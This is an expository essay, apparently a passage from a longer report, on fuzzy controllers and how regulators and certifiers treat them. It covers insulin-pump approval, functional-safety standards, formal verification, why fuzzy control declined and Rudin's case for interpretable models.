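If the sensor data look unreliable, or if the pump has been delivering its minimum or maximum for too long, the system switches to a preset rate for up to 90 minutes and then returns to manual mode. An alarm for severely low glucose sounds at 54 or 64 mg/dl, depending on the sensor, and the user can't turn it off.

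These safeguards are less independent than the speed limit on the Sendai subway. The alarm and the dosing program rely on the same glucose sensor, and the FDA points out that a falsely high reading could make the pump give too much insulin and keep the low-glucose alarm silent. A finger-prick blood test is a separate check. The older sensor needed one every 12 hours for calibration. The newer one doesn't need any, which is more convenient for patients but removes a routine comparison with a second instrument.

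Patients who disagree with the pump's dosing can turn off automatic mode, but they cannot change the correction factor while it is on. An operator of Assilian's steam engine, by contrast, could have rewritten the controller's rules. Some patients enter a false amount of carbohydrate to get the dose they want, which the manufacturer advises against.

### After approval

As a condition of approval, the FDA required a study that followed at least 2,000 American users for at least a year, using pump data and monthly surveys. If none of them had an episode of severe low blood sugar in a year, the study could rule out a rate above about 0.15 per 100 patients a year, a far lower limit than the main trial could set. Such a study can also reveal faults that appear only with wear, software updates or ordinary carelessness.

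The algorithm has since changed. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025) for an approval that April covers an updated version that calculates automatic corrections and daily adjustments differently. The agency approved further changes to the system in August and December. All of these approvals are supplements to the file it opened for the 670G in 2016.

The largest set of results comes from ordinary use. *Closed-loop therapy*, a 2025 review, cites data from more than 100,000 users of the 780G, whose glucose was in range 72% of the time and below it 2% of the time. These figures are close to the trial's, which suggests that its results were not limited to carefully chosen patients. But they are averages, and could look good even if a few people came to serious harm.

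### Rivals without fuzzy rules

Most competing systems, including Tandem's Control-IQ, CamAPS FX and Omnipod 5, use model predictive control, in which a mathematical model forecasts glucose and the program chooses doses based on the forecast. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* notes that fuzzy logic is the less common approach. Regulators have approved both kinds of system, so rules written in words can't have been a condition of approval.

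People also praise methods other than fuzzy logic for being easy to follow. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a 2026 review, describes PID control as transparent because it is simple, but notes that it reacts only after glucose has left its target.

Researchers disagree about whether the 780G controls glucose better than its rivals. *Response to* (Forlenza and Sherr, 2024) answers a letter whose title attributed the pump's superior results to "Algorithm Design, Not Bias". Data from ordinary users can't settle the question, because people who choose different pumps may also differ in age, income, training and earlier glucose control. Settling it would take a randomised trial like FLAIR, with the rival algorithms running on the same pump and sensor and aiming for the same glucose target.

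## What certifiers examined, then and now

People use the word "certified" for several kinds of official acceptance, which differ in what somebody actually checks. Fuzzy controllers have met four of them:

| Kind of acceptance | What it settles | Fuzzy example |
|---|---|---|
| Language standard | How engineers write a program so that other makers' tools can use it | IEC 61131-7, the standard for fuzzy programs |
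| Product approval | Whether a company may sell a product for a stated use | The 780G insulin pump |
| Functional-safety assessment | Whether safety equipment is reliable enough, and whether its makers developed it carefully enough | Controllers designed to meet IEC 61508 |
| Permission to operate | Whether an installation may open to the public | The Sendai subway |

Checking a program against a language standard isn't certification in the strict sense, because nobody decides whether the system is safe for its purpose. A program can fully comply with the standard and still output a dangerous command.

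### A standard for writing fuzzy programs

Programmable controllers are the small industrial computers that run factory machines. In the early 1990s, each maker had its own way of writing fuzzy programs for them. IEC's *Programmable controllers* (2000), the final text of IEC 61131-7, gave makers a common language, so a customer could move a fuzzy program from one maker's equipment to another's.

The language specifies much of what a rule's wording leaves undefined. According to the IEC's 1997 draft, a program file lists the points that define each membership function and names the methods for "and", for combining rules and for defuzzification. Anyone with the complete file can work out the controller's output by hand.

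The draft also sets a minimum for every conforming system. At this basic level, "and" means the smaller of the two degrees, and each conclusion is a fixed number. If several rules reach the same conclusion, the system keeps only the largest of their weights before it takes the weighted average.

Multiplication is optional, so the heater from the earlier examples might not run on a basic system. If an engineer adapts it, the two rules that order no change have weights of 0.5 and 0.4 at the usual reading, and the system keeps only the 0.5. The result is (−25 + 20) / 1.4, a cut of 3.6 points instead of 5. The change is at least visible in the file to someone who knows where to look. The draft's examples of features that manufacturers may add end with "please dream on", though manufacturers must list any they add.

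The final standard has clauses on the language and on compliance, and annexes on theory and examples, but no clause on safety. Its requirements incorporate only two other documents, one on vocabulary and one on programming languages. The draft also referred to IEC's standard for equipment requirements and tests, but never mentioned safety.

NEMA's *Programmable Controllers* (2005), the American adoption of the standard, warns in a general foreword that conformance "does not by itself assure a safe installation". It lists system design, operating practices and maintenance among the things a manufacturer can't control. The IEC has no mark of approval for conforming equipment and takes no responsibility for it.

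An optional feature of the draft lets the designer choose whether the output takes a fixed default or stays as it was when no rule applies. Leaving the output alone could be disastrous if a heater is running at full power. Because the draft is a language standard rather than a safety standard, it accepts either choice, and somebody who knows the machine has to decide which one is safe.

The draft's example is a good test of readability because specialists wrote it to teach others. It is a six-rule program for a crane that carries a hanging container. One rule sets the motor power to "pos_big", but the program defines only "pos_high".

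The worked calculation for a container 12 yards from its target and hanging at an angle of 4 degrees has a less obvious problem. The draft uses three rules to get 7.5 kilowatts, but two of them are not in the printed program. Only one rule in the program applies at this reading, and its output is 12 kilowatts. Committees circulate drafts partly to catch such errors, but the people who prepared this example missed them even though it had only six rules. Software would have flagged only the undefined word.

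### Eighty-six rules and a watchdog

Gerhard Schildt had argued that engineers could check a fuzzy controller for nuclear plants because it needs so few rules. He and Kahn later worked out a design in more detail in *Safety Relevant Design of a Fuzzy Controller*. They propose that inspectors validate the operating system and the standard fuzzy calculations just once, and then validate only the rules for each new application. They thought "an expert without any computer science" could validate the rules.

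They found that a limited number of rules was enough and gave 86 as an example. Their sample controller, for temperature and steam pressure, has two inputs with seven terms each, one input with three terms, and two outputs. Each printed rule sets one output, so a complete rule base would need 7 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 294 rules. If the 86 rules come in pairs, one for each output, they cover 43 of the 147 possible combinations of input terms.

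Schildt and Kahn print 29 of the rules, and nine use names that the program does not define. Eight set "Var_Coolings", although the definitions call this output "Var_Cooling". The ninth sets the change in heating to "H_Medium", which is not a defined term. The software that turns the list into a working program would presumably reject unknown names, so the mistakes were probably in the printed version and not in a running controller.

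An expert reader would be more useful for catching a mistake that the software accepts. Judging by the neighbouring rules, "H_Medium" should be "N_Medium", a medium cut in heating at high steam pressure. If somebody had typed "P_Medium" instead, the program would have run and raised the heating at high pressure. A person comparing that rule with its neighbours would have a good chance of noticing the error.

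Other rules are harder to judge. If the temperature is far too low and still falling slowly, and the steam pressure is "large", the printed rules call for a medium rise in heating and a large cut in cooling. Apart from the misspelt "Var_Coolings", the names are valid, and both changes make sense for the temperature. But "large" is fully true only at the top of the pressure range, which the program scales from 0 to 1. To judge whether adding heat there is safe, the expert would need to know what pressure the top of the range represents and how much the vessel can withstand, and the rule list doesn't include either figure.

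Schildt and Kahn backed up the rules with a shutdown mechanism. Part of the controller, the scanner, checks whether any rule applies. If the scanner stops, or if no rule has applied for a set time, simple separate circuits close a "safe gate" that blocks the controller's commands, and the process shuts down. Shutting down when the rule base has a gap is much safer than repeating the last command.

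They also wanted to run the same program on three sets of hardware to guard against failed components and electrical interference. In such systems, two of the three must usually agree.

None of these safeguards detects a wrong rule. All three computers would calculate the same wrong order and agree on it, and the watchdog does not react as long as some rule applies. Readability matters in this design because the main defence against a mistake in the rules is an expert reading them. Schildt and Kahn report no trial of whether experts can find such mistakes, and the errors in their own list suggest that it takes more care than they implied.

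### What an integrity level measures

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, which concerns equipment that has to work correctly to prevent harm. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For equipment that has to act only occasionally, SIL 1 allows a probability of failure between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 each time it is needed. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

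Bsiss and Benaissa, in *Functional Safety of FPGA Fuzzy Logic Controller*, calculated the level for a fuzzy controller built into a programmable chip. Two copies of the controller run side by side, and a separate module compares their results. If the diagnostic tests find a dangerous fault, the system cuts power to its outputs.

The calculated probability of failure was about 0.0027, within the range for SIL 2. The power supply contributed about four fifths of this and the fuzzy controller about 0.3%, so the controller was roughly 300 times less likely to fail than the supply.

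These figures cover faults such as a signal stuck at one value, damaged memory or a drifting clock. If a designer reversed the sign of every command in the rule base, both copies would produce the same wrong action and the calculated probability would not change. A report that a fuzzy controller "meets SIL 2" on this basis is therefore good evidence about its electronics but not about its rules.

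The standard deals with design mistakes separately, because a wrong rule is wrong from the first day and has no failure rate. Its software part, IEC 61508-3, lists techniques such as reviews, testing and formal methods, with recommendations that vary in strength by integrity level. Assessors then check whether the developers chose suitable techniques and used them properly. Readable rules can make a review easier, but the developers still have to do the review and record it.

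In a table of techniques for designing software, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 marks "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2, 3 and 4, and makes no recommendation either way for SIL 1. The entry concerns software that reasons about a fault and decides how to correct it while the equipment is running. A fixed set of fuzzy rules that adjusts a heater does not do this. Developers may also use a technique marked "not recommended" if they justify it to the assessor. Although the standard is sometimes cited as forbidding artificial intelligence in safety equipment, this entry does not rule out fuzzy control. Nor does its readability count as a point in its favor under the entry.

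### A controller reduced to a table

The inference controller, a later design aimed at SIL 4, is a better argument for readability because it removes nearly everything a reader might overlook. Its designers thought the complexity of ordinary software made approval at that level practically impossible. They pointed out that a list of approved systems from TÜV, a group of German testing organisations, prohibited even PID control in safety-related applications.

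The controller has no general-purpose processor and does no arithmetic. It works in three steps:

1. Converters sort each measurement into one of a few intervals and give the interval a binary code.
2. The controller joins the codes together to form an address in a read-only memory.
3. It sends the number stored at that address to the machine as its order.

A separate circuit monitors these steps. Each successful step helps recharge a capacitor. If the steps stop for any reason, the capacitor runs down and a relay shuts off the controller and the machine.

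Inspectors can check the memory by back translation, a method TÜV Rheinland developed for approving software. Several inspectors independently read the program out of the finished machine, in case a faulty compiler has changed it, and work out what it does. With ordinary software, they have to reconstruct the program's purpose from a long list of machine instructions. In the inference controller, each memory entry is already a rule, such as "if the angle is in this interval and the speed in that one, apply this current". An inspector can read the rule to check both that the engineers stored it correctly and that it makes sense.

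This method supports the idea that people can verify a controller by reading it. An established certification body developed the method, the inspectors have a definite task, and they read exactly what the machine uses. The rule table for Schildt and Kahn's controller, by contrast, has to pass through membership functions, blending and a compiler before it produces an order.

The method is practical only when the table is small. In the designers' first example, the controller uses a table of 63 entries to turn a one-metre pointer to a chosen angle. An inspector who spent ten seconds on each entry could read them all in under eleven minutes. The designers also built a controller for a robot arm that turns and extends, and that controller has two memories of about half a million entries each. Reading those at the same speed would take about 350 eight-hour days.

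The designers could reduce the robot's tables to about 18,500 entries by splitting them into a chain of smaller ones, which would take between six and seven days to read. But inspectors would then have to follow results from one table to the next, as in the fuzzy hierarchies described earlier. The robot's entries also approximate a mathematical formula for the arm's motion, so an inspector could check each number against the formula but could hardly judge it by common sense.

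The designers also had to give up gradual membership, and with it the blending that Abramovitch credited to fuzzy logic. They described their robot controller as fuzzy with "rectangular" membership functions, but these are ordinary sets.

If the heater's three terms for the error had hard edges halfway between their peaks, "on target" would cover everything from 5 degrees too hot to 5 degrees too cold. A steady tank would get no extra heat at 4.9 degrees too cold and the full 50 points at 5.1. The designer would need 21 intervals for each input and 441 entries to narrow "on target" to half a degree either way, with equal intervals and the same precision for the rate of change. The inference controller's designers saved space by using narrow intervals only near the target and suggested adding more of them there to reduce the remaining error.

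Their pointer controller overshot by less than 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), and they reported that it outperformed the best PID controller they could design. These results came from experiments, since reading the 63 entries could not have shown how far the pointer would swing. The designers built a prototype and argued that assessors could approve it for SIL 4, but they reported no certificate.

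### Flight software and formal proof

Aviation authorities put more weight on how a company develops software than on whether its control method is easy to follow. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) describes American practice at the time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expected developers to follow DO-178B, an industry document since replaced by DO-178C, or to show by other means that their software was airworthy. Developers following DO-178B had to produce, among other things, clear requirements, a plan for testing them, the source code, test results and records of every problem.

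Jacklin wrote about adaptive controllers, which keep adjusting themselves after delivery. The FAA had not certified any for civilian airspace. Gain scheduling was easier to approve because engineers fix the sets of constants in advance and can test each set under the conditions they chose it for.

For certification, a fuzzy controller with fixed rules and membership functions would be in much the same position as gain scheduling. If it kept changing its membership functions during flight, it would be adaptive, and the unchanged wording of its rules would not help an inspector much.

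According to Jacklin, software most often fails its validation tests because somebody left out a requirement or defined it badly. The developers may prove that the program does what they designed it to do, then discover that they designed the wrong thing. Reading the rules is a weak defence against this, because the written rules contain no mistake and the reader has to know what is missing.

Formal verification is a stronger check of the existing rules. Engineers write down a property the controller must have, and a computer program tries to prove that it holds for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. If the property doesn't hold, the program can often find an input that violates it.

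The heater is simple enough to verify by hand. One sensible property to check is that the controller never raises the power when the tank is at or above its target and is not cooling. The original design changes the power by 5e + 50d. Under these conditions neither e nor d is positive, so the change can't be positive either, and the property holds everywhere in the range. With the earlier typing error in the rule for "on target, steady", the proof fails at e = 0 and d = 0.

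A second property might be that the controller never cuts the power when the tank is more than 3 degrees too cold. This property fails at the usual reading of 4 degrees too cold. But the cut in power there is deliberate, so the engineer should correct the property, not the rules. A proof is only as good as the properties people choose, and readable rules help them decide whether the property or the rules are wrong.

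Researchers have used this approach on larger fuzzy systems. In a study summarised by ScioWire, they corrected a fuzzy AI system for a safety-critical task, then verified that the corrected version did not violate its specifications. They wanted to show that engineers can build such a system so that it remains both explainable and open to proof, not that fuzzy logic performed better than other methods.

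That is a more useful claim than saying that people can read the rules, because the proof covers the blending between rules as well as their wording. The proof does not depend on the words, though, because the computer works with the curves and the arithmetic and would reach the same result if every term had a meaningless name. Researchers have also proved properties of small neural networks, which have no worded rules. Like the stability proofs, a proof about what happens to the machine, such as that the tank never boils, requires a model of the machine as well as the controller.

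### What present rules ask of interpretability

Recent AI rules mention interpretability much more often than older safety standards did. They generally include it as one requirement among several, and the term usually means that people can understand a system's output well enough to use it properly.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices and safety components of machines. These systems must be "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. A model with unreadable internals can meet this requirement if its users get adequate information about its output and limits. Separate articles require risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and a company can't meet those requirements by showing that its model is readable.

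A simple fuzzy controller might not count as AI under the AI Act. The Act's introductory text excludes systems based on rules that people alone have defined to carry out operations automatically. The heater's nine handwritten rules seem to fit that description, but the same text counts some systems that draw inferences from encoded human knowledge as AI, so the boundary isn't clear. If an engineer used ANFIS to learn the membership functions from data, the controller would probably fall within the Act. A controller outside the Act still has to meet the ordinary safety law for its product.

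In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for explanations that are understandable, reliable and relevant to the user, with the right amount of detail at the right time. A pilot may need a short reason within seconds, while an engineer or accident investigator may need a full record afterwards. A complete rule table could suit the investigator but be useless to the pilot. EASA also asks developers for evidence about their data, training and testing, and an explanation doesn't replace that evidence.

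In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC issued ISO/IEC TR 5469, an advisory technical report on functional safety and AI. It sorts AI technologies by whether developers can apply existing functional-safety standards to them in full, in part with additional methods, or not at all. A small fixed rule base would be a good candidate for the first group, mainly because engineers can specify and test it like other software. The report also discusses using conventional safety functions to protect equipment that an AI system controls, which is essentially the arrangement at Sendai.

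Also in 2024, the US FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The regulators want companies to tell users about a device's purpose, development and performance and, "when available", its logic. They thus allow for devices whose logic nobody can state, which is consistent with the FDA's approving the 780G without discussing readable rules.

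American law gives readability a direct legal effect in one area. Some software that advises doctors does not count as a medical device, and so needs no FDA approval, if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The readable basis replaces official review, on the assumption that doctors will use it to form their own judgement. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, and an automatic insulin pump never could, because it delivers the dose before anyone has reviewed it.

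The assumption is plausible for a doctor with time and relevant training. But neither the volunteers in the insulin-advice study nor the sonographers in the ultrasound study clearly did better when a system explained its advice.

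## Why fuzzy control lost its prominence

In 1990 Japanese shoppers knew the word "fuzzy" from washing machines and television commercials. The journalist Fujiki, in a profile of the fuzzy researcher Junji Nishino for Japan's University of Electro-Communications, writes that people seldom hear the word now and that many may find it nostalgic, but that the technique did not die out. That is roughly right. The advertising faded, but research, industrial use and the method's reputation among engineers each followed a different course.

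### What faded and what did not

Research on fuzzy logic kept growing. The United Nations' patent agency, WIPO (2019), found that papers on the subject first reached 200 a year in 1991 and increased moderately after that. Patent filings held steady from the late 1980s and then rose somewhat, to between 1,500 and 2,000 a year in 2015 and 2016.

Fuzzy logic declined only relative to machine learning. From 2013 to 2016, patent filings for fuzzy logic grew by 16% a year, while those for machine learning grew by 28%. Over three years, fuzzy logic filings rose by about 56% and machine learning filings by about 110%, so the ratio of the first to the second fell by about a quarter. These counts cover every use of fuzzy logic, and fuzzy control alone may have done worse.

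Few people have counted the controllers in use. In 2007, Wei and Craig surveyed specialists in ore-grinding mills for *Grinding Mill Circuits*. They wrote to 850 people and the members of a mining institute but received only 68 responses, so their sample may not be typical. PID control came first, with 63%. Fuzzy logic came fourth in their chart, behind multivariable control (which adjusts several linked quantities together) and expert systems, but ahead of neural networks and model predictive control. Fuzzy control was still in use in this industry seventeen years after Matsushita's washing machine.

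Ore mills also suit fuzzy control. Among the survey respondents who controlled particle size, 62% reported that people mainly made the adjustments for a finer product by hand, and Abramovitch had thought fuzzy control especially useful for replacing an operator whose rules already existed. But the survey covered ore mills, so it doesn't show how many cement kilns, car transmissions and appliances still use fuzzy rules.

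Suppliers continued to offer the method. Control Global's *Advanced Process Control Makes Good Business Sense*, a trade article, quotes a speaker who named fuzzy logic as one of three main strategies for advanced process control. MathWorks' *What Is Fuzzy Logic?* lists washing machines, microwave ovens and camcorders among its uses. The mention of camcorders suggests that the list is old, and neither source gives sales figures.

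The best evidence on the method's standing comes from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC). In March 2018 its industry committee, chaired by Tariq Samad, asked members how much impact various methods had had in practice, and 66 of 77 replied. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Industry Engagement with Control Research*, and a newsletter from IFAC (2019) report the results:

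| Method | High impact now | Low or no impact now | High impact expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| Model predictive control | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Robust control | 26% | 35% | 42% |
| Intelligent control | 24% | 38% | 59% |
| Nonlinear control | 21% | 44% | 42% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 38% | 44% |

The table has no separate row for fuzzy control. "Intelligent control" is a loose name for methods borrowed from AI, usually including fuzzy rules and neural networks, so fuzzy control alone would probably have scored no higher than the 24% for intelligent control. That is far behind PID control, but close to robust, nonlinear and adaptive control, which the newsletter calls "crown jewels of control theory". Like most methods that researchers admired, fuzzy control had disappointed in industry.

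The survey may also underrate fuzzy control. According to Samad (2018), in *IFAC Industry Committee*, 34 of the 66 respondents had experience in the process industries, 14 in aerospace and 10 in the car industry. Few would have known what control method a rice cooker used. Samad also found that control specialists were often unaware of successes outside their own fields.

A single survey can't show a decline. Fuzzy control also already had little standing among control theorists. Fujiwara and colleagues, the Matsushita engineers, recall a well-known Japanese control scholar telling them that there could be no such thing as fuzzy control. At an IFAC conference in 1996, the audience split into supporters and opponents, who ignored the speakers and shouted at each other. Two years later, in the debate with Zadeh, Athans called the thousands of papers and applications "a waste of human effort",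 according to Abramovitch.

### Why attention moved on

Fujiwara and colleagues call fuzzy theory a child of the bubble economy. They say neural networks and then genetic algorithms became fashionable after it. They suggest that if fuzzy theory had arrived five years later, one of those might have had the appliance boom instead. If they are right, we would expect sellers to have moved quickly to a newer term while the controllers kept working.

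Sellers moved quickly. One year after the first washing machine, Matsushita launched an improved one, tuned it with a neural network method, and began to call such products "neuro-fuzzy". It also added the idea of learning to its "clever fuzzy" slogan. When Katayama reviewed the field for Sanyo in *Applications of Neuro Fuzzy Technology in Consumer Electronics Products* (1995), the combination was already common in intelligent appliances. Fashion therefore explains well what happened to "fuzzy" as an advertising word, but it explains much less about refineries and aircraft, because their buyers had never chosen a controller for its name.

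Neural networks also had a practical advantage, since they could adjust a fuzzy system's membership functions. The improved washing machine had five inputs, including the amount of laundry and how well the detergent had dissolved, and the engineers found it hard to set the functions for all of them. Their first neuro-fuzzy method was well known among researchers but needed too much memory for an appliance, so they replaced it with a simpler one that adjusted as few membership functions as possible.

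In another design, one small neural network estimated how easily the dirt would come off, which determined the soaking time, and a second estimated how easily the laundry would dry, which adjusted the spin time. They learned from 192 and 120 examples, respectively, and allowed the engineers to use fewer fuzzy rules. Neural networks thus began to replace fuzzy rules in products that still had "fuzzy" in their name. Their main growth came much later. WIPO found that patent filings on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, grew by 175% a year from 2013 to 2016, two decades after the fuzzy boom had ended.

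Cheap computing may also have hurt fuzzy control by making it practical to run model predictive control, the forecasting method that most of the 780G's rivals use. Fujiki gives a similar explanation, writing that better mathematical analysis and faster computers made it possible to solve problems that had been too hard to model.

Model predictive control probably limited fuzzy control's expansion in industry more than it took existing business away. The timing fits displacement poorly, because a 2011 report from the IEEE Control Systems Society describes model predictive control as a standard method in various industries since the 1980s, before the fuzzy control boom peaked. Samad and colleagues cite a count of several thousand applications by 2003, mostly in refining and chemicals, which were not the fields that had made fuzzy control well known. Model predictive control also could not easily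 have taken over cheap appliances, since some makers of digital thermostats were still using 8-bit processors in 2012. In ore mills, Wei and Craig found that it was gaining popularity but still ranked below fuzzy logic.

PID control was a more serious obstacle. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society, it works reasonably well in most applications, generally needs no model of the process, and is fairly easy to tune, either by established rules or with software from all the major vendors. Promoters said fuzzy control needed no model and was quick to design, but a plant manager with a well-tuned PID controller already had both advantages.

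Engineers could also improve PID control with simple additions such as feedforward, which corrects for a measured disturbance before it upsets the process. A member of Samad's committee commented that industry underuses these additions. Commercial aircraft still fly with gain-scheduled PID controllers, partly because certifying anything new takes so long. Some researchers now treat fuzzy logic as another addition to PID control, and *Review on PID, fuzzy and hybrid fuzzy PID controllers* (Mohindru, 2024) covers the combination for chemical plants. The strength of PID control explains why fuzzy control remained a minority method, but it can't explain why fuzzy control lost attention after 1990, because engineers had the same alternative during the boom.

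Part of the apparent decline may be a change of name, since some companies selling to Americans already avoided the word "fuzzy" in the early 1990s. *Fuzzy Theory in Computer Vision* (2025) examined 4,305 publications on fuzzy methods for analysing images. The number of these publications rose steadily from the late 1980s, but since 2000 their abstracts had used "fuzzy" less and words such as "model" more. A search for "fuzzy" would miss any paper that had dropped the word.

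This kind of absorption is hard to confirm in products. Samad and colleagues know of successful control designs that companies have never publicised. Inspecting a product may not reveal it either. Matsushita's first fuzzy washing machine stored only a table of washing times, so a rival who read its memory would have found no sign that fuzzy rules had produced them.

### Whether readability failed

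Engineers do not seem to have left fuzzy control because its rules became unreadable. If they had, they should have left first where rule bases had grown large, and moved to methods that were easier to read. Athans did argue that large systems lost their transparency, and Matsushita's engineers did struggle with five inputs. But the engineers struggled to set the membership functions, not to read the rules, and they solved the problem with neural networks, even though they knew that nobody could read what a neural network had learned.

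Industry's other choices also suggest that readability was not decisive. Users accepted model predictive controllers even though operators can't easily follow their calculations. Researchers, too, moved to model-based fuzzy control for stability analysis, as Precup and colleagues explain, and not for clearer rules.

None of these surveys, reviews and recollections shows that a failure of transparency caused the decline. Makers had seldom used readability to sell fuzzy control, so few customers can have felt cheated when its readability proved limited. The evidence fits better with industry placing little value on readable rules than with it trying to rely on them and being disappointed. That is a poor result for anyone who expected readability to win customers, but it leaves open whether the rules helped the engineers who had them.

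### Two forecasts from 1998

During Zadeh's debate with Athans, Karl Åström noted that exponential growth tends to flatten out and asked when this would happen to fuzzy control. Zadeh replied that fuzzy control would keep growing in importance. He said its name might disappear but it would move into the mainstream, though this might take some time.

Zadeh was right that research would continue to grow. He was half right about the name, which shoppers rarely see now but engineers and patent offices still use. His prediction about the mainstream was less accurate. Twenty years later, 38% of the IFAC respondents thought that intelligent control as a whole had had little or no impact. Some of them may have overlooked fuzzy designs under other names, but if so, Zadeh's forecast is nearly impossible to check, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether a method was absorbed or abandoned.

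Abramovitch based his own forecast on the work of Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School on "disruptive" technologies. These technologies at first perform worse than established ones but are cheaper, simpler or more convenient. They find new customers, improve faster than those customers' needs grow, and eventually take over the older market, as personal computers took over from minicomputers.

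Abramovitch expected fuzzy control to eventually outpace conventional control by starting at the low end of the market. Nobody would design an advanced optimal controller for a vacuum cleaner, so fuzzy engineers had no competition in that market. He thought cheap sensors would help, because many difficult control problems would become easy once engineers could measure every important part of a machine.

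The takeover did not happen, as the 91% for PID control shows. Samad and colleagues give one reason sensors did not transform large plants as Abramovitch expected. The labour to install a sensor often costs more than the sensor itself, and keeping it working in a corrosive or very hot place adds to the cost. They note that engineers can use advanced algorithms to reduce the number of sensors, which is the opposite of Abramovitch's trade.

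Abramovitch's broader expectation, that feedback would spread into many new products, has more support. Samad and colleagues found that patents mentioning control systems grew 7.6-fold between 1998 and 2017, while patents overall grew 3.2-fold. Patents are only a rough guide to products, and these were not limited to consumer goods. Abramovitch had also said that the algorithms in such products need not be fuzzy, which proved more accurate than his forecast.

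### The turn to explainable AI

After about 2016, many AI researchers became concerned that nobody could follow the reasoning of deep neural networks, although the networks performed well. Work on this problem became known as explainable AI. It gave fuzzy researchers a more favourable comparison, because almost any list of worded rules looked clear next to a deep neural network. During the boom, the main rival of a fuzzy controller had been the PID controller, which specialists could analyse thoroughly.

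Some fuzzy logic researchers benefited from the new interest in AI without making readability their main argument. According to Fujiki, the AI boom helped Nishino, who values fuzzy logic for flexible, human-like judgement. Nishino defines a term such as "hot" over several measurements, including temperature, humidity and wind. His team of simulated footballers used fuzzy sets with 46 dimensions. A complete rule table for 46 separate inputs, with three terms each, would need about 9 × 10²¹ rules, so he was not offering a system that an operator could read through.

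Others put readability first. Fernandez and colleagues wrote in 2019 that fuzzy systems tuned by evolutionary algorithms "must play an important role" in explainable AI. They argued that a "quest for accuracy" had encouraged models that people could not inspect. They also cited the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski's older principle that what a computer learns should resemble the descriptions a human expert might give, and come in pieces that a person can grasp one at a time.

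"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" connected readability to safety more directly than OMRON or Togai had done. It argued that nobody can fully measure qualities such as fairness, reliability or robustness, but that if a system can explain its reasoning, people can check whether that reasoning is sound in these respects. On this view, readability is a way to inspect a system as well as a convenience for its designers. Such inspection works only if the words in the rules keep their meaning during tuning and inspectors can find the faults.

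## Present claims for models with readable parts

An inherently interpretable model's own structure explains it, without the need for a second model. Researchers now recommend such models for decisions about bail, credit and medical care. The models' parts are rules, curves or named concepts that a person can read, much like the rules of a fuzzy controller. Assilian wrote the rules for his steam engine himself, but a computer learns most of these parts from data.

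### Rudin's case

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for these models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Developers often try to make a black box acceptable by building a simpler model that imitates it and offering that as an explanation. Rudin objects that if the imitation matched the original everywhere, nobody would need the original, so the imitation must be wrong in some cases. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and users can't tell which cases those are.

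An imitation can also reproduce the original's outputs while using different information. American courts use a secret scoring system called COMPAS to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so ProPublica's model could have used race even if COMPAS did not.

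Recent work supports her distrust of such explanations. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned explanations from four popular methods into predictors and measured how well these reproduced the original model on new data. The best method depended on how the inputs were related. Selbæk and Hammer also damaged some explanations on purpose and found that some widely used quality scores were higher for the damaged versions. The usual interpretability indices for fuzzy systems have a similar weakness, since they can't detect reversed rules.

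Rudin also argues that a black box is often unnecessary. When the data are a table of meaningful quantities, such as ages and blood tests, much simpler models are often about as accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of three rules that a computer had learned:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
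2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict an arrest.

If none of the rules applies, the list predicts no arrest. A short list also makes clerical mistakes less likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the COMPAS surveys will contain an error.

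Rudin argues that accurate simple models exist because limited data is rarely enough to identify one best model. Many different models fit about equally well, and a large, varied collection of them, which she calls the Rashomon set, probably includes a simple one. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

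Whether a readable model can match a neural network's accuracy depends on the problem. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input, remain competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones, but lose accuracy where inputs interact strongly. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables. The methods that performed best at predicting quantities were explainable boosting machines, which are additive models built from many small decision trees, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data.

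Black boxes have improved too. On *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, tuned combinations of neural networks and of decision trees were among the leaders. *TabAbax* (2026) gives a leaderboard of 99 methods on 51 tables, in which a large pretrained model called Kumo-Tabular won about 95% of its head-to-head comparisons. But a method can win nearly every comparison by a small margin, so a win rate doesn't show how much accuracy a readable model would lose. A hospital needs to know that loss for its own patients.

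Rudin argues convincingly that when a model is its own explanation, the explanation can't differ from the calculation. That establishes an early step in the argument from "readable" to "safe", but a faithful explanation doesn't show that the calculation is right.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

Two years before Rudin's paper, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers call models interpretable without saying what they mean. He distinguished three forms of transparency:

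- Simulatability means that a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability means that each input, setting and step has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training method, for example because they can prove that it always arrives at a single solution.

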